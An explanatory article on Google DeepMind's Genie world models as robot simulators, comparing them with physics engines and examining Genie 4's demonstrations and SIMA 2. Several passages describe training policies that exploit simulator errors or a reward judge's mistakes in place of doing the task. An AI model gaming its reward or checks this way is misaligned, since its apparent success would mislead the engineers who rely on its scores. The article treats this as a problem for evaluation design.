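# Genie 4 as a simulator for training and testing robots and embodied agents

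## Physics engines and generated worlds as robot simulators

A robot simulator is a program that stands in for the physical world while a robot learns a task or engineers test what it has learned. The established kind is the physics engine, which stores objects' positions, masses and contacts and computes their motion from equations. The newer kind is the world model, a learned model that predicts the next observation from past observations and an action. Genie 4 is a world model that Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) presented in *Genie 4* on 27 October 2026 as Google DeepMind's new real-time world simulation. Both kinds of simulator can show a robot a moving scene, but they differ considerably in what else they can supply.

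### Why robots practise in simulation

The program being trained, called the policy, turns what a robot or agent observes into its next action. A policy that learns by trial and error needs many trials, and most of the early ones go badly. On a real arm, each trial takes seconds and wears the gears, and someone has to reset the objects afterwards. A wild swing can break the arm or hurt a bystander. Simulators avoid most of these problems. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) report in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field, that modern simulators run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, faster than real time, and can repeat an experiment exactly, which is impossible with real hardware. They credit such training with four-legged robots that cross difficult terrain and drone-racing policies that outperformed human champions. Embodied agents (AI systems that act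 through a body, real or virtual, in a space they perceive) need practice environments for the same reasons, even when the body is a character in a game.

A rollout is one run of a policy, in a simulator or in the real world. It is closed-loop if the policy chooses each action after seeing the result of the previous one. If the gripper arrives a centimetre to the left of the cup, a closed-loop policy can detect the error and correct it, while a recorded list of commands would continue unchanged and miss the cup. A simulator for closed-loop rollouts must therefore compute the result of whatever action the policy chooses. A video library of any size can't do this by itself, because the policy will take actions that nobody filmed.

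The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a policy moves from a simulator to the real world. Aljalbout and colleagues call it the performance gap and define it as |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where π is the policy and J is its expected total reward in each environment. They use "reality gap" for the mismatch between the environments themselves, such as wrong friction or a motor that responds late. A simulator doesn't have to be perfect, because a policy may tolerate a large mismatch with little loss of performance. But even a small mismatch can cause a severe loss, because training favours whatever scores well, including tricks that work only in the simulator. When a policy learns to exploit the simulator's errors instead of doing the task, this is usually called model exploitation.

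### What a simulator has to supply

A simulator used for training must provide a state, a response to each action, observations and a reward. The state is the full condition of the robot and its surroundings at one moment, and the response to an action gives the next state. Observations are the part of the state that the robot's cameras and other sensors would pick up. The reward is a number for how well the task is going, or at least a test of success at the end. For a state s and an action a, Aljalbout and colleagues write the response as T(s, a), the observation as O(s) and the reward as R(s, a). Training looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of γᵗR over all time steps t, where the discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

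MuJoCo, short for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact, is a physics engine for robotics and related research. The company Roboti first developed it. Google DeepMind acquired it, made it free in October 2021 and opened its source code in May 2022, according to MuJoCo's *Overview*. DeepMind therefore owns both a physics engine and a simulator that generates worlds, Genie. A MuJoCo user describes a scene in a text file that lists bodies, joints and motors. The engine represents the scene's state as a list of numbers, mainly the position and velocity of everything that can move. MuJoCo's *Simulation* gives the general form of the equation for how the state changes as dx/dt = f(t, x, u), where x is the state, u the control signals and t the time. In each step, the engine finds which bodies touch, solves for the forces between them and calculates accelerations. A numerical integrator then moves the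 scene forward by a short interval.

The user can inspect every intermediate result, from contact forces to simulated sensor readings. Runs are also deterministic, so a user can copy the state at any moment into a second simulation, step both, and get identical results. If the robot drops something, an engineer can go back half a second and try a different grip.

A reward has to be added to a physics engine separately, but this is easy because the reward is only a formula over numbers the engine already holds. Farama's *Push*, the manual page for a standard practice task in MuJoCo, describes a seven-jointed arm that must push a block across a table to a target. The reward is 0 if the block lies within 5 centimetres of the target and −1 if it doesn't. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that such rewards often use information that no real sensor would provide, so scores in the simulator and the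 laboratory may measure slightly different things.

Masses, colours and friction are also numbers, so roboticists can vary them on purpose. This is called domain randomization, and it is one of the main ways to ease the move to a real robot. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. The network then located real objects to an accuracy of 1.5 centimetres. They reasoned that with enough variety in the simulated images, the real world may look to the network like "just another variation".

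*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes the method more fully. Engineers first build a simulator close to the real system and calibrate it, so that the random variations might include the real system's behavior. They then train a policy to score well on average across all the variations, often using a network with memory. Memory plausibly helps because the first touch can reveal whether an object is heavy or slippery, and the policy can then adjust. They often deploy the policy on the real robot without further training. The method requires a simulator whose physical parameters, such as mass, can be adjusted.

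### Worlds generated frame by frame

A generative world model has no such setting. What it has is a probability distribution over pictures:

p(next frame | past frames, actions, text)

This is a one-frame version of the formula in *World Model for Robot Learning*, a research survey by Hou, Li and colleagues (2026). The model takes the frames so far, the latest action and any written description, and samples a plausible next frame. It then adds that frame to the past and samples another. This is autoregressive generation, and language models produce text in the same way, one piece at a time. Shlomi Fruchter, who co-leads the Genie project, makes that comparison in Google's *Ask a Techspert* and adds that Genie runs "with no game engine running in the background". If a ball rolls when a user bumps into it, that is because the model has learned that balls in videos do. The program doesn't keep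 an explicit list of the objects in the scene.

How useful such a model is to a robot depends heavily on what counts as an action. A model is action-conditioned if its next frame depends on the exact control command it receives. For a robot arm, *BridgeV2W* (2026) specifies that command as either the gripper's position, rotation and opening or the angles of the joints. Text steering is looser, since a user changes the scene by typing an instruction. Hou and colleagues count both as actions in a broad sense, but they judge that pictures which look right but don't follow the command have little value for closed-loop decisions. That seems correct, because a good model given the text "the gripper pushes the cup" will generate a gripper pushing a cup, whether or not any policy could have sent the commands to do it.

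Autoregression also causes drift, in which objects or layout gradually change without any cause in the scene. The model generates each frame from earlier ones, so if the cup's handle comes out slightly thicker in one frame, the model continues from the thicker handle. A physics engine also accumulates numerical errors, but they won't make the handle disappear.

The formula also leaves out the reward, so a separate component has to evaluate the generated images. Hou and colleagues describe several systems with such a component, including World-Env, where it predicts the reward and when to stop, and RISE, where it scores progress on the task. This component can make errors of its own, and a policy in training can learn to exploit them as easily as it can exploit faulty physics.

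Researchers use these models anyway, and *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) groups the uses into four categories: making training data, supplying the environment and rewards for trial-and-error learning, evaluating policies, and planning with images of possible futures. The requirements differ by use. A video used as a demonstration needs to show the task done properly once, while a model used to evaluate policies has to show a bad command failing.

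### One push, simulated twice

If a cup replaces the block in Farama's task, somebody must first give the cup a shape, a mass and a friction coefficient in MuJoCo. The engine then tracks the cup's state with 13 numbers: three for position, four for orientation and six for linear and angular velocity. The policy sends four numbers, three to move the gripper and one for its fingers, which stay closed in this task. The engine applies each action for 20 steps of 0.002 seconds, so the policy acts 25 times a second. The cup's state doesn't change until the gripper touches it. The engine then computes the push, the friction from the table and the resulting acceleration, and the cup slides or tips. The policy receives 25 numbers that describe the gripper and the cup, and the rollout ends after 50 actions, or two seconds.

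Afterwards, an engineer can read out how far the cup slid, how much it tilted, when contact began and how hard the gripper pressed. She can also double the cup's mass and rerun the same two seconds. The measurements are exact for the simulated cup, but they are only as accurate for the real cup as the mass, friction and contact equations used in the simulation.

A world model can start from a photograph of the same table. Nobody measures anything. What the program stores is the run of frames so far, or a compressed version of them, and the network's weights, which are the same for every scene. A single colour frame at 1280 by 720 pixels comes to about 2.8 million numbers, and none of them is the mass of the cup. If the model is action-conditioned, the policy's command goes in and a frame comes out with the gripper slightly further along. When gripper and cup meet, the cup does what similar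 cups did in the training videos. A full mug and an empty one can look identical from the side, so the photograph may not settle whether this one slides or topples, and two samples from the same start may disagree. (That need not be a fault. A person who saw only the photograph couldn't say either.)

When a robot arm pushes a cup in a world generated from a photograph, the output is a video. To measure how far the cup moved, an engineer needs a second program that tracks it and estimates scale. The video doesn't record the force of the push. If the arm briefly hides the cup, whether it reappears in the same place depends on how much of the past the model can still use. However, starting from a photograph of a cluttered kitchen with a wet towel over the cup would take no more setup work. Building that kitchen in a physics engine would take a long time, and simulators usually treat solid objects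 as perfectly rigid, which makes them poorly suited to towels.

### The Genie models before Genie 4

Internet video is plentiful training data, but it comes with no record of which buttons anyone pressed. Google DeepMind's first Genie model therefore learned its own set of actions from the video (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024, *Genie*). During training, one network takes the past frames and the next frame and encodes the change between them as one of eight codes. Another network reconstructs the next frame from only the past frames and the code, so the code has to capture the most important change, such as a jump. After training, the user picks a code at each step and the model generates the next frame.

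That model had 11 billion parameters and learned from 30,000 hours of two-dimensional platform games. It could use only 16 frames of context and produced about one frame a second. Bruce and colleagues also trained a smaller version on videos of robot arms, without using the recorded motor commands. Its eight codes came to represent consistent movements such as "down", "up" and "left", and it learned how a bag of crisps deforms. These codes are very different from joint angles, so a policy for a real arm would need some translation between the two.

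*Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) moved to three-dimensional worlds in December 2024, controlled by keyboard and mouse. A world could stay consistent for up to a minute, though most examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds. PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google’s Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025) gives Genie 2's top resolution as 360p. DeepMind put SIMA, its agent for game worlds, into a generated scene with a red door and a blue door and told it which to open. In one outtake, a ghost appears in a garden although the player has done nothing.

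Genie 3 followed in August 2025. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report that the model runs in real time at 720p and 24 frames a second, that its worlds stay consistent for a few minutes, and that its visual memory reaches back as far as one minute. At that rate one frame lasts about as long as one action in the pushing task, but Genie 3's controls were for navigation. Anything beyond moving and looking came mostly through "promptable world events", in which the user types a change, such as new weather or a new character. Parker-Holder and Fruchter list the limited range of actions among the model's weaknesses and note that the agent does not necessarily perform these events. They also say that Genie 3 has no information about an agent's goal, so something outside the model has to judge whether the agent succeeded.

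On 29 January 2026 Google released a version as Project Genie, a web prototype for adult subscribers to its AI Ultra plan in the United States. Each generated world is limited to 60 seconds and may not follow real-world physics, and characters sometimes respond late (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). The prototype left out promptable events.

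## Genie 4's robot demonstrations, October 2026

When DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026, only Google's trusted testers could use it. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reported that AI Ultra subscribers and early partners of the Gemini API, which lets outside programs call Google's models, would get access in the following weeks. *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced the rollout to eligible Ultra subscribers on 18 November. Developers got access a day later, and Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026) advertises 720p worlds with sound and real-time controls. Members of the cheaper AI Pro plan could only join a waitlist, according to overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026).

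The API matters more to roboticists than the web version does. A person can explore a generated kitchen in a browser, but a robot's software has to request frames and send actions automatically, many thousands of times.

As of early December 2026, no robotics team appears to have published results from Genie 4. DeepMind has reported none of its own, and Hadsell and colleagues still describe the robotics work as exploring "early applications". Outside developers have had the API for little more than two weeks, which is short for a robotics experiment, so the lack of results is weak evidence about how useful the model will be. For now, most of the evidence comes from DeepMind's own demonstrations.

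### How Gemini steers a scene

According to Hadsell and colleagues, Genie 4 relies on Gemini Omni, Google's video-generating model, to anchor the simulation in real-world appearance and behaviour, and on other Gemini models for the reasoning that helps keep a scene coherent. No detailed account of how Omni does this is public. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that too little is known about Genie 4's internal representation to say whether it keeps some kind of spatial map.

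Gemini 3.8 Flash, another Google model, handles the steering by breaking the goal in a user's prompt into smaller steps and monitoring the scene as Genie 4 generates it. Gangwar reports that Flash adjusts the steps in real time if the user asks for an unplanned change. According to Popular AI, it also checks whether each step has been completed.

Suppose a user types that a robot should fill the first row of a lab plate. Flash might plan for the robot to draw liquid into a pipette, move to the first well, dispense, and go on to the second. Genie 4 generates frames for the first step while Flash monitors them. Once the pipette appears full, Flash moves on to the next step. If the user now asks for a colleague to walk in and bump the table, Flash has to add that to the plan and revise the remaining steps.

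A frame-by-frame generator probably needs this kind of help because it can produce plausible next frames without bringing the task closer to its end. Flash keeps the event in order by making the scene follow the plan. This is useful for directing films but troublesome for testing robots.

### One minute, two minutes or three

Gangwar and gen-ai.news' *Google’s Genie 4 world model adds audio, more realistic worlds* (2026) both report that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, compared with one minute for Genie 3. But when DeepMind launched Genie 3, it said the model's worlds stayed consistent for a few minutes. If all these figures measured the same thing, Genie 4 would be no better at this than Genie 3, and possibly worse.

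The figures probably measure different things. The one-minute figure that Genie 4 doubled could be how long Genie 3's visual memory lasts or the time limit on Project Genie sessions. Memory seems more likely because the claim is about consistency, but neither news report specifies which.

Hadsell and colleagues list "around a minute of continuous interaction" among Genie 4's limitations. According to overfeed.news, the 18 November update lengthened Genie 3's sessions from 60 seconds to three minutes, so anyone who needs a long session may be better off with the older model.

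A minute is long enough for a robot to perform a single skill, but not for a whole job. At 25 actions a second, the rate of the pushing task in MuJoCo, a minute allows 1,500 actions, or 30 two-second pushes. Filling a common 96-well lab plate in that time would leave the arm about 0.6 seconds per well.

### Checkers, a pipette and Scrabble tiles

One of DeepMind's demonstrations shows Apollo, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, at a checkers board. Genie 4 generates the robot, the board and the room. The planner is Gemini 4 Argon, a model from a newer Gemini family than Flash. Hadsell and colleagues say that Argon writes a detailed multi-step plan for the task and that Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while it renders the simulation.

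Suppose it is Apollo's turn. Argon chooses a move and divides it into captioned steps, perhaps "the robot reaches for the piece nearest its left hand" and then "it sets the piece down one square diagonally forward". After the first caption, Genie 4 generates frames in which an arm reaches for a piece, because that is a plausible continuation of a picture of a robot at a checkers board with that caption. After the second, it generates frames in which the hand carries the piece to a new square. Because the captions are interleaved with the frames, Argon can direct a long event without describing all of it at the start.

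This is hard because Argon has to pick a legal move and describe it in a way that a video generator can follow, and Genie 4 has to follow the caption promptly and leave every other piece where it was. Checkers would be a good test for drift because a game starts with 24 pieces on 32 dark squares, and somebody could count the pieces after each move and check their positions against the rules. DeepMind has not published such a count, and Hadsell and colleagues note that they shortened the sequences in their recordings.

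The pipetting demonstration was generated from a one-sentence prompt describing a UR5, a six-jointed industrial arm from Universal Robots, that holds a pipette and dispenses liquid into a lab plate, "triggering tiny electric sparks". Hadsell and colleagues present it among their examples of complex events with plausible causes and effects. For these examples, Gemini interprets the prompt and makes a plan behind the scenes.

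The prompt calls for sparks, which dispensing liquid into a plastic plate would be unlikely to produce in reality. A film-maker would be glad to get them anyway, but a roboticist needs a scene in which the result depends on the liquid, the plate and the movement of the arm, regardless of the prompt.

On 13 October, two weeks before the launch, Google showed a related experiment in which Argon steered Gemini Omni, instead of Genie 4, through 33 steps to arrange Scrabble tiles. Mistakes are easy to spot in this task because one wrong tile spoils a word, and 33 steps is a long sequence to keep in order. The experiment is fairly impressive evidence that Argon can plan and that a video model can follow a long plan.

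It is much weaker evidence about handling tiles. If a real arm completed each step correctly 98% of the time, and errors were independent, it would complete 33 steps without a mistake only about half the time (0.98³³ ≈ 0.51). Small errors in gripping and placing add up this way in every long task. A video model can leave these errors out, which may make the result look better.

### Who moves the robot

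In these demonstrations, a video model generates the robot's movements as images. Hadsell and colleagues state that in all the Genie 4 recordings, users navigated and controlled the camera with a standard keyboard and mouse, and steered the scene with text prompts. For the robotics example, the text came from Argon. The keyboard and mouse move the viewpoint and the text determines what the robot does, so no input specifies a joint angle or gripper position.

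In the robotics passage, headed "Experimenting with Genie 4 and Gemini Robotics", DeepMind mentions only Argon's plan and Genie 4's rendering. The heading could suggest that one of DeepMind's robot-control models was driving Apollo, but the published account includes no motor policy, meaning a policy that outputs commands to the robot's motors. DeepMind may have tried more than it has described.

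DeepMind's work with real robots shows the difference. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes separate models for planning and movement. Gemini Robotics ER 2 observes the room, plans the steps and tracks progress. Gemini Robotics 2 converts camera images and language into motor control. When someone asks a real Apollo 2 to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf, Gemini Robotics 2 has to make the robot walk to the table, grasp the can, carry it to the shelves and put it in the bin, and any of these movements can go wrong.

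In the checkers demonstration, Argon's role resembles that of ER 2, but Genie 4 replaces everything that comes after the plan: the motor policy, the robot's body, the board and the pieces. A real robot given the step "pick up the piece" may close its fingers too early or knock over the neighbouring piece, whereas Genie 4 receives the same step as a caption and generates a hand picking up a piece. The generated Apollo also isn't constrained by the limits of real motors. Parada writes that DeepMind's robots still need to move faster, but a video model can show a humanoid moving at any speed that looks natural.

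The checkers demonstration can't test whether a motor policy for Apollo works, because nothing in it calls one. The footage would be equally smooth if a team had a skilled policy, a policy that drops every third piece, or no policy at all.

Argon is arguably a policy itself, with sentences as its actions, and testing a planner is useful. The footage might reveal that Argon's plan places a piece before picking one up, or leaves out the removal of a captured piece. But the test is easy even for a planner, because a good plan for a real robot takes account of what the robot can reach, carry and see, and Genie 4 may not enforce those limits. If Argon instructs Apollo to pick up a piece beyond its reach, a real robot will fail, and the planner can learn from that. Genie 4 may instead lengthen the arm slightly or slide the piece closer, because the caption describes the robot picking it up.

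Text-steered footage could still have some use as demonstrations for a robot to imitate, but someone would have to work out which motor commands could produce the movements in the video and whether a real arm could perform them.

### What a robot team would still need

A team that wanted to train the UR5 to pipette in Genie 4 would first need a way to send Genie 4 joint-level commands. The arm has six joints, so each command would hold at least six numbers, plus one for the pipette's plunger. Genie 4 would also have to respond to small differences between commands, because a policy can't learn to aim if turning the wrist one more degree doesn't change the next frame. API access alone doesn't solve this, because it only lets a program send the same key presses and text prompts as a person, but faster.

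The team would also need calibrated cameras, meaning cameras whose position and lens are known well enough to convert pixels into millimetres. If a 720p picture shows a table one metre wide, each pixel covers about 0.8 millimetres. Neighbouring wells on a 96-well plate are 9 millimetres apart, or between 11 and 12 pixels. That's enough to see roughly where the pipette is if the scale stays fixed, but a generated video has no physical lens, and its apparent scale can drift. Many robots also use several cameras, for example one on the wrist and one above the table, and the pipette's position has to be consistent across their pictures.

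Pictures often don't show whether a robot's tool is touching a surface. A pipette pressed against the bottom of a well may look the same as one hovering just above it, but the pressed one can bend its tip or block the flow of liquid. Real robots can detect this contact with force sensors or from the load on their motors, but Genie 4 supplies only pictures and sound. A click could in principle indicate contact, but Hadsell and colleagues list audio accuracy as an area for improvement, and a click wouldn't measure the force.

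Trial and error also requires returning the arm, the plate and the liquid to a known starting condition after every attempt. Genie 4 can start a scene from an image, so a team could use the same photograph each time. But the model has to fill in what the photograph doesn't show, such as how full the bottle behind the plate is or what the far side of the table looks like when the camera turns, and it may do so differently at each start. A team also can't save the full state of the scene halfway through an attempt and return to it, as it can in a physics engine, unless Google offers access to the model's internal memory.

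Then there is the matter of repeatable runs. An engineer who changes a policy and sees it do better wants to know that the change was responsible. If the same start and the same commands can lead to different results, she has to average over many runs. To distinguish a policy that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time, by the usual statistical standards, she would need about 200 runs of each. At one minute per run, that comes to nearly seven hours of generated video. This is affordable for a final test but painful if she wants to compare fifty versions of a policy. (Fixing the random numbers that the generator uses would help, if Google allows it, since she could then run both policies under the same conditions.)

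Finally, the team would need a program that judges success from the generated frames. Flash already monitors the frames and checks steps, so it seems natural to use it for this too.

### When the generator has read the goal

Using Flash, or a similar Gemini model, as the judge could be criticized as circular. Genie 4 generates the successful action described in the instruction, and a related model then judges that the action succeeded. Such a test can give a high score without measuring anything about the robot.

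In a real laboratory, a motor policy that aims a pipette at the centre of a well will fill that well. If it aims 4.5 millimetres to one side, directly above the plastic between that well and the next, the liquid lands on top of the plate, where it may run into both wells and spoil two samples.

With text steering, Genie 4 receives the same caption for both attempts: the robot dispenses liquid into the well. The input doesn't include the 4.5 millimetres, so Genie 4 generates the same kind of video for both, most likely one in which liquid enters a well. The judge finds that this video matches the step it was given and reports success for both attempts.

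The problem doesn't depend on the judge being careless. Suppose it is very good and reports exactly what the video shows. The chance of a reported success is still the same for good aim and bad aim, because the aim had no influence on the video:

P(success reported | good aim) = P(success reported | bad aim)

When these probabilities are equal, a reported success is no evidence that the policy aims well. Running the test a thousand times wouldn't help, because the results would measure how reliably Genie 4 follows captions about pipettes.

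Flash's normal role could make this worse. If it detects that a step hasn't happened, it is supposed to keep the event on track, which could mean prompting Genie 4 again until the liquid goes in. This is sensible when a user wants to see a robot fill a plate. But an engineer testing a robot needs to see the failed first try, and the repeated prompting would replace it with a success.

A user could ask for a failure by writing a caption that says the robot misses the well, and Genie 4 would presumably generate a spill. Such clips might be useful for teaching another program to recognise spills, but they are not evidence about when a particular policy would miss, because the person who wrote the caption decided that the robot would miss.

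A better reply is that the objection applies to how DeepMind steered these scenes, not to world models in general. An action-conditioned model could receive the command that puts the pipette 4.5 millimetres off target and show it about six pixels from where it should be. Withholding the goal from the generator would also help. DeepMind did this with Genie 3 in its SIMA tests, according to TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*. In the checkers demonstration, by contrast, Genie 4 receives each step of the plan in words.

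Hiding the goal may not be enough. Videos of people using pipettes mostly show the liquid going into the well, because few people publish videos of spills. A model trained on such videos may show a near miss as a hit even with no caption, and a judge trained on similar videos may not detect the error. To check for this, a team could send a sample of the same commands, including many bad ones, to a real UR5 and count how often the generated video matches the result on the real plate. DeepMind has not published such a comparison for Genie 4.

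### DeepMind's stated limits and its case for robotics

DeepMind discloses many of the model's weaknesses. Hadsell and colleagues write that visual details and object permanence can drift, and that the drift is more noticeable in longer runs, after several complex edits or when the user moves around. Practice in a generated world tends to involve all three conditions. A mobile robot moves around constantly, and a planner like Argon changes the scene through a series of captions.

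Viewers have found likely examples of drift in the launch footage. Popular AI collected comments from Hacker News, where people noticed a second castle appearing in a dragon sequence and a castle tower changing from square to round within about eleven seconds. In another clip, a motorcyclist appears to gain a helmet, although DeepMind had prompted for him to wear none. These casual observations of selected clips can't establish how often drift occurs, but they do show that it can happen within seconds, even in footage DeepMind chose to publish. Such changes are harmless in a dragon ride, but if a well on a simulated lab plate moved by its own width, a robot would be practising on the wrong target.

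Genie 4 also can't reproduce real locations with perfect accuracy, according to Hadsell and colleagues. It therefore can't be relied on as a digital twin, a simulated copy that matches the measurements of a specific real scene. A factory checking whether a robot arm will clear a shelf, for example, needs the simulated shelf to be at its true height. The limitation matters less for general training, because a robot that will work in many kitchens doesn't need an exact copy of any one of them. Legible text often appears only when the initial description includes it, which could be a problem for robots that have to read labels on bottles.

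There is little quantitative evidence on how accurate Genie 4's physics is. Popular AI notes that the launch examples show plausible physical behaviour but don't compare it with measured motion. It suggests simple tests, such as repeating a collision under changed conditions, or having an agent pick up an object, put it down and return to it after several other actions. Both tests would be informative for robotics, especially if the testers reported every run.

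DeepMind still argues for using the model, mainly because its environments are varied and realistic. Hadsell and colleagues call the combination of Argon's captions and Genie 4 "an infinite playground for robotics simulations", and they argue that training and testing agents in more lifelike environments brings their deployment in the physical world closer. The argument about variety is a good one, because a robot that has only seen tidy laboratories may well fail in a flooded one, and Genie 4 can generate a flooded laboratory from a single sentence. But "playground" overstates what has been shown. In the demonstrations published so far, a planner describes the robot's actions, and the robot's own controller does not carry them out.

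Jack Parker-Holder, who worked on Genie 2, Genie 3 and Genie 4, argues more narrowly that world models will help most with simulating human behaviour. This is plausible because physics engines are worst at simulating people. An engine can calculate how a cup slides when an arm pushes it, but no standard equation predicts when a person at the table will reach for the cup. Having robots practise around real people is slow and can hurt them, while video of people is abundant. Gangwar also reported more natural human movement as one of the main improvements in Genie 4.

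Text steering is less of a handicap for this purpose. A caption could send a child running into the kitchen while the robot carries a hot pan, and the robot's designers wouldn't need to control the child's joints. But the child would need to react to the robot, by stopping when the arm swings out or coming closer when it stays still. Genie 4 would therefore have to receive the robot's actual movements and respond to them correctly. Hadsell and colleagues list modelling complex interactions between users, several independent agents and a shared environment as an ongoing research challenge.

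## SIMA 2: an agent that practises in Genie 3 worlds

In the Genie 4 demonstrations, captions determined what the robot did, and no agent sent its own movements to the model. In an earlier experiment, an agent called SIMA 2 did send its own movements to Genie 3. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) announced it on 13 November 2025 as an agent for three-dimensional virtual worlds. It receives the screen image a player would see and presses the keys a player would press. It learned to play in video games and research simulators, then practised in worlds that Genie 3 generated, where its scores improved.

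### From SIMA 1 to SIMA 2

SIMA stands for Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the first version, SIMA 1, in March 2024. It was designed to follow instructions in many games rather than get high scores. It learned more than 600 skills, such as "turn left" and "climb the ladder", but it couldn't produce text and understood only the vocabulary in its training data.

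SIMA 2 is built around Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller and faster language models. According to the technical report *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, December 2025), the agent receives 720p video frames, its instruction, and a record of recent frames and its own reasoning and replies. It gets no coordinates or other hidden information from the game. It outputs text in a fixed format, which a simple program converts into presses of any of 96 keyboard keys, mouse clicks and small mouse movements. It can also reason in words before acting. When told to go to "the house colored like a ripe tomato", it works out that it should walk to the red one.

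SIMA 2 trained in three research environments and seven commercial games, including *No Man's Sky*, *Valheim* and *Goat Simulator 3*. Most of the data came from people playing, with their key presses recorded alongside the video. In some sessions, one person gave instructions while another carried them out, so that each instruction came before the action. Gemini Pro, a larger model, added reasoning and dialogue to a small number of good examples. The agent then learned by trial and error on tasks that a program could check.

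Without this gameplay training, Flash-Lite succeeded on only 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks in these environments, and Gemini Pro on 7.0%. But the training also lowered Flash-Lite's score by about 15% on a mathematics test and about 20% on a science test. The SIMA Team calls these reductions modest.

On average, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 in the ten training environments. TechCrunch, in *SIMA 2 playing different games* (2025), reported success rates of 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for human players, so doubling SIMA 1's rate would put SIMA 2 a little over 60%. The comparison with humans slightly favours SIMA 2 because people often ran out of time. Some tasks allowed only three seconds, and people did better without the limits.

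The SIMA Team also tested the agent in two games it had never trained in, the Viking survival game *ASKA* and *Minecraft*, where the tasks came from a set called MineDojo. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in each game. In *Minecraft*, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA 1 did so in two. The tasks are hard for people new to the games, who succeeded on about 19% of a sample of the *Minecraft* tasks and 32% of a sample from *ASKA*.

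### The practice loop

An agent would normally need recordings of people playing *ASKA* to get better at the game. The SIMA Team used Gemini models instead of those people. The training loop starts when one Gemini model, the task setter, receives the current scene and writes an instruction the agent can probably carry out from there, such as "Pick up the sticks". SIMA 2 then attempts the task using keyboard and mouse controls.

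A separate Gemini model scores the video of the attempt from 0 to 100. Its rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions, and a score of 50 or more counts as a success. The attempt and its score go into a store of experience, which the developers use to train the next version of the agent. That version makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats. The task setter can also receive the scores, so it can assign more of the kinds of tasks the agent does badly.

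The team first ran this in *ASKA* with a fixed list of tasks and no task setter. The original SIMA 2 succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, its successors scored above 50 on every task, and their average was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game. The skills they learned included finding a rain collector and putting out a campfire.

In a second *ASKA* experiment, the task setter chose the tasks, concentrating on skills that help a player progress. It gave the agent extra practice with the crafting menu, which the agent had struggled with at first. Researchers then gave the trained agent instructions throughout a new game, and it built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original SIMA 2 did.

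### Results in the generated worlds

SIMA 2 could already navigate Genie 3's photorealistic worlds before it had practised in them. Joe Marino, a member of the team, showed TechCrunch the agent identifying and interacting with benches, trees and butterflies. The agent had trained only in games and research simulators, so this is decent evidence that its ability to navigate doesn't depend on cartoonish graphics.

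For the practice experiment, the SIMA Team split a set of Genie 3 worlds into urban ones, where the agent practised, and natural ones, where it was only tested. The tasks were mostly navigation. In one urban world the agent had to find a lollipop in a candy store, and in one natural world it had to reach a red mushroom.

After practice, scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more. In the natural worlds, the practised agent beat the original on most of the tasks. The second result is more interesting because the agent had never entered those worlds before, so it can't have memorised them.

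The score gains can't be read as gains in the success rate. A 25-point gain from 30 to 55 turns a failure into a success, but the same gain from 60 to 85 only makes an already successful attempt tidier.

These are also the only improvements in the technical report that come from practice in generated worlds. The doubling over SIMA 1, the 26 kinds of *Minecraft* task and the *ASKA* shelter all come from ordinary games, whose programs track where everything is.

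### Why this agent suits Genie better than a robot arm does

SIMA 2 can operate in Genie 3 worlds with almost no adaptation because it already works from 720p frames and moves with the keyboard and mouse commands that Genie 3 accepts. To work with a robot arm, Genie would need to respond to joint angles.

The agent's tasks also require much less precision than pipetting. An agent that walks towards a bench and ends up 10 centimetres to the left has still reached it, but a pipette 4.5 millimetres off target has missed the well. The agent can also usually see when it has drifted off course and turn back, whereas a robot that spills a sample can't undo the spill.

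Genie 3 also receives only the agent's movements, not its goal, as Parker-Holder and Fruchter point out. This keeps the test from being circular, as it would be if the model were given the goal. If the agent turns left when it should turn right, Genie 3 has no instruction that would lead it to show a successful right turn.

However, withholding the instruction may not be enough. In an ordinary game, the red mushroom has a location before anyone finds it. Genie keeps no explicit list of objects, so a mushroom that has never appeared on screen may not be anywhere yet. If the text describing the world mentions a red mushroom, the model might generate one in whatever direction the agent explores. The agent would then get credit for a search it didn't have to do. One control would be to send in an agent that presses random keys and count how often it comes across the mushroom.

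A SIMA-like agent could plausibly practise in Genie 4 too, since Genie 4 also accepts keyboard and mouse input, though only for about a minute at a time. The developers would have to keep the agent's instruction from Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model that steers Genie 4's scenes. Otherwise, if the agent were told to find a mushroom, Flash could add one to the scene.

### An unlimited curriculum

A curriculum here is a series of tasks and environments that becomes harder as the agent improves. It is useful because an agent learns little from tasks it always or never completes. Parker-Holder and Fruchter argue that world models make it possible to train agents in "an unlimited curriculum of rich simulation environments".

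A world model could make a new environment whenever the agent needs one, whereas DeepMind needs a licence for each game, and a game contains only what its developers built. If the agent easily finds a bench in a sunny park, the next park could be foggy or crowded, or have the bench behind a hedge. Genie 3's text events could also add surprises partway through, such as a storm. Parker-Holder and Fruchter suggest using these events to prepare agents for unexpected situations.

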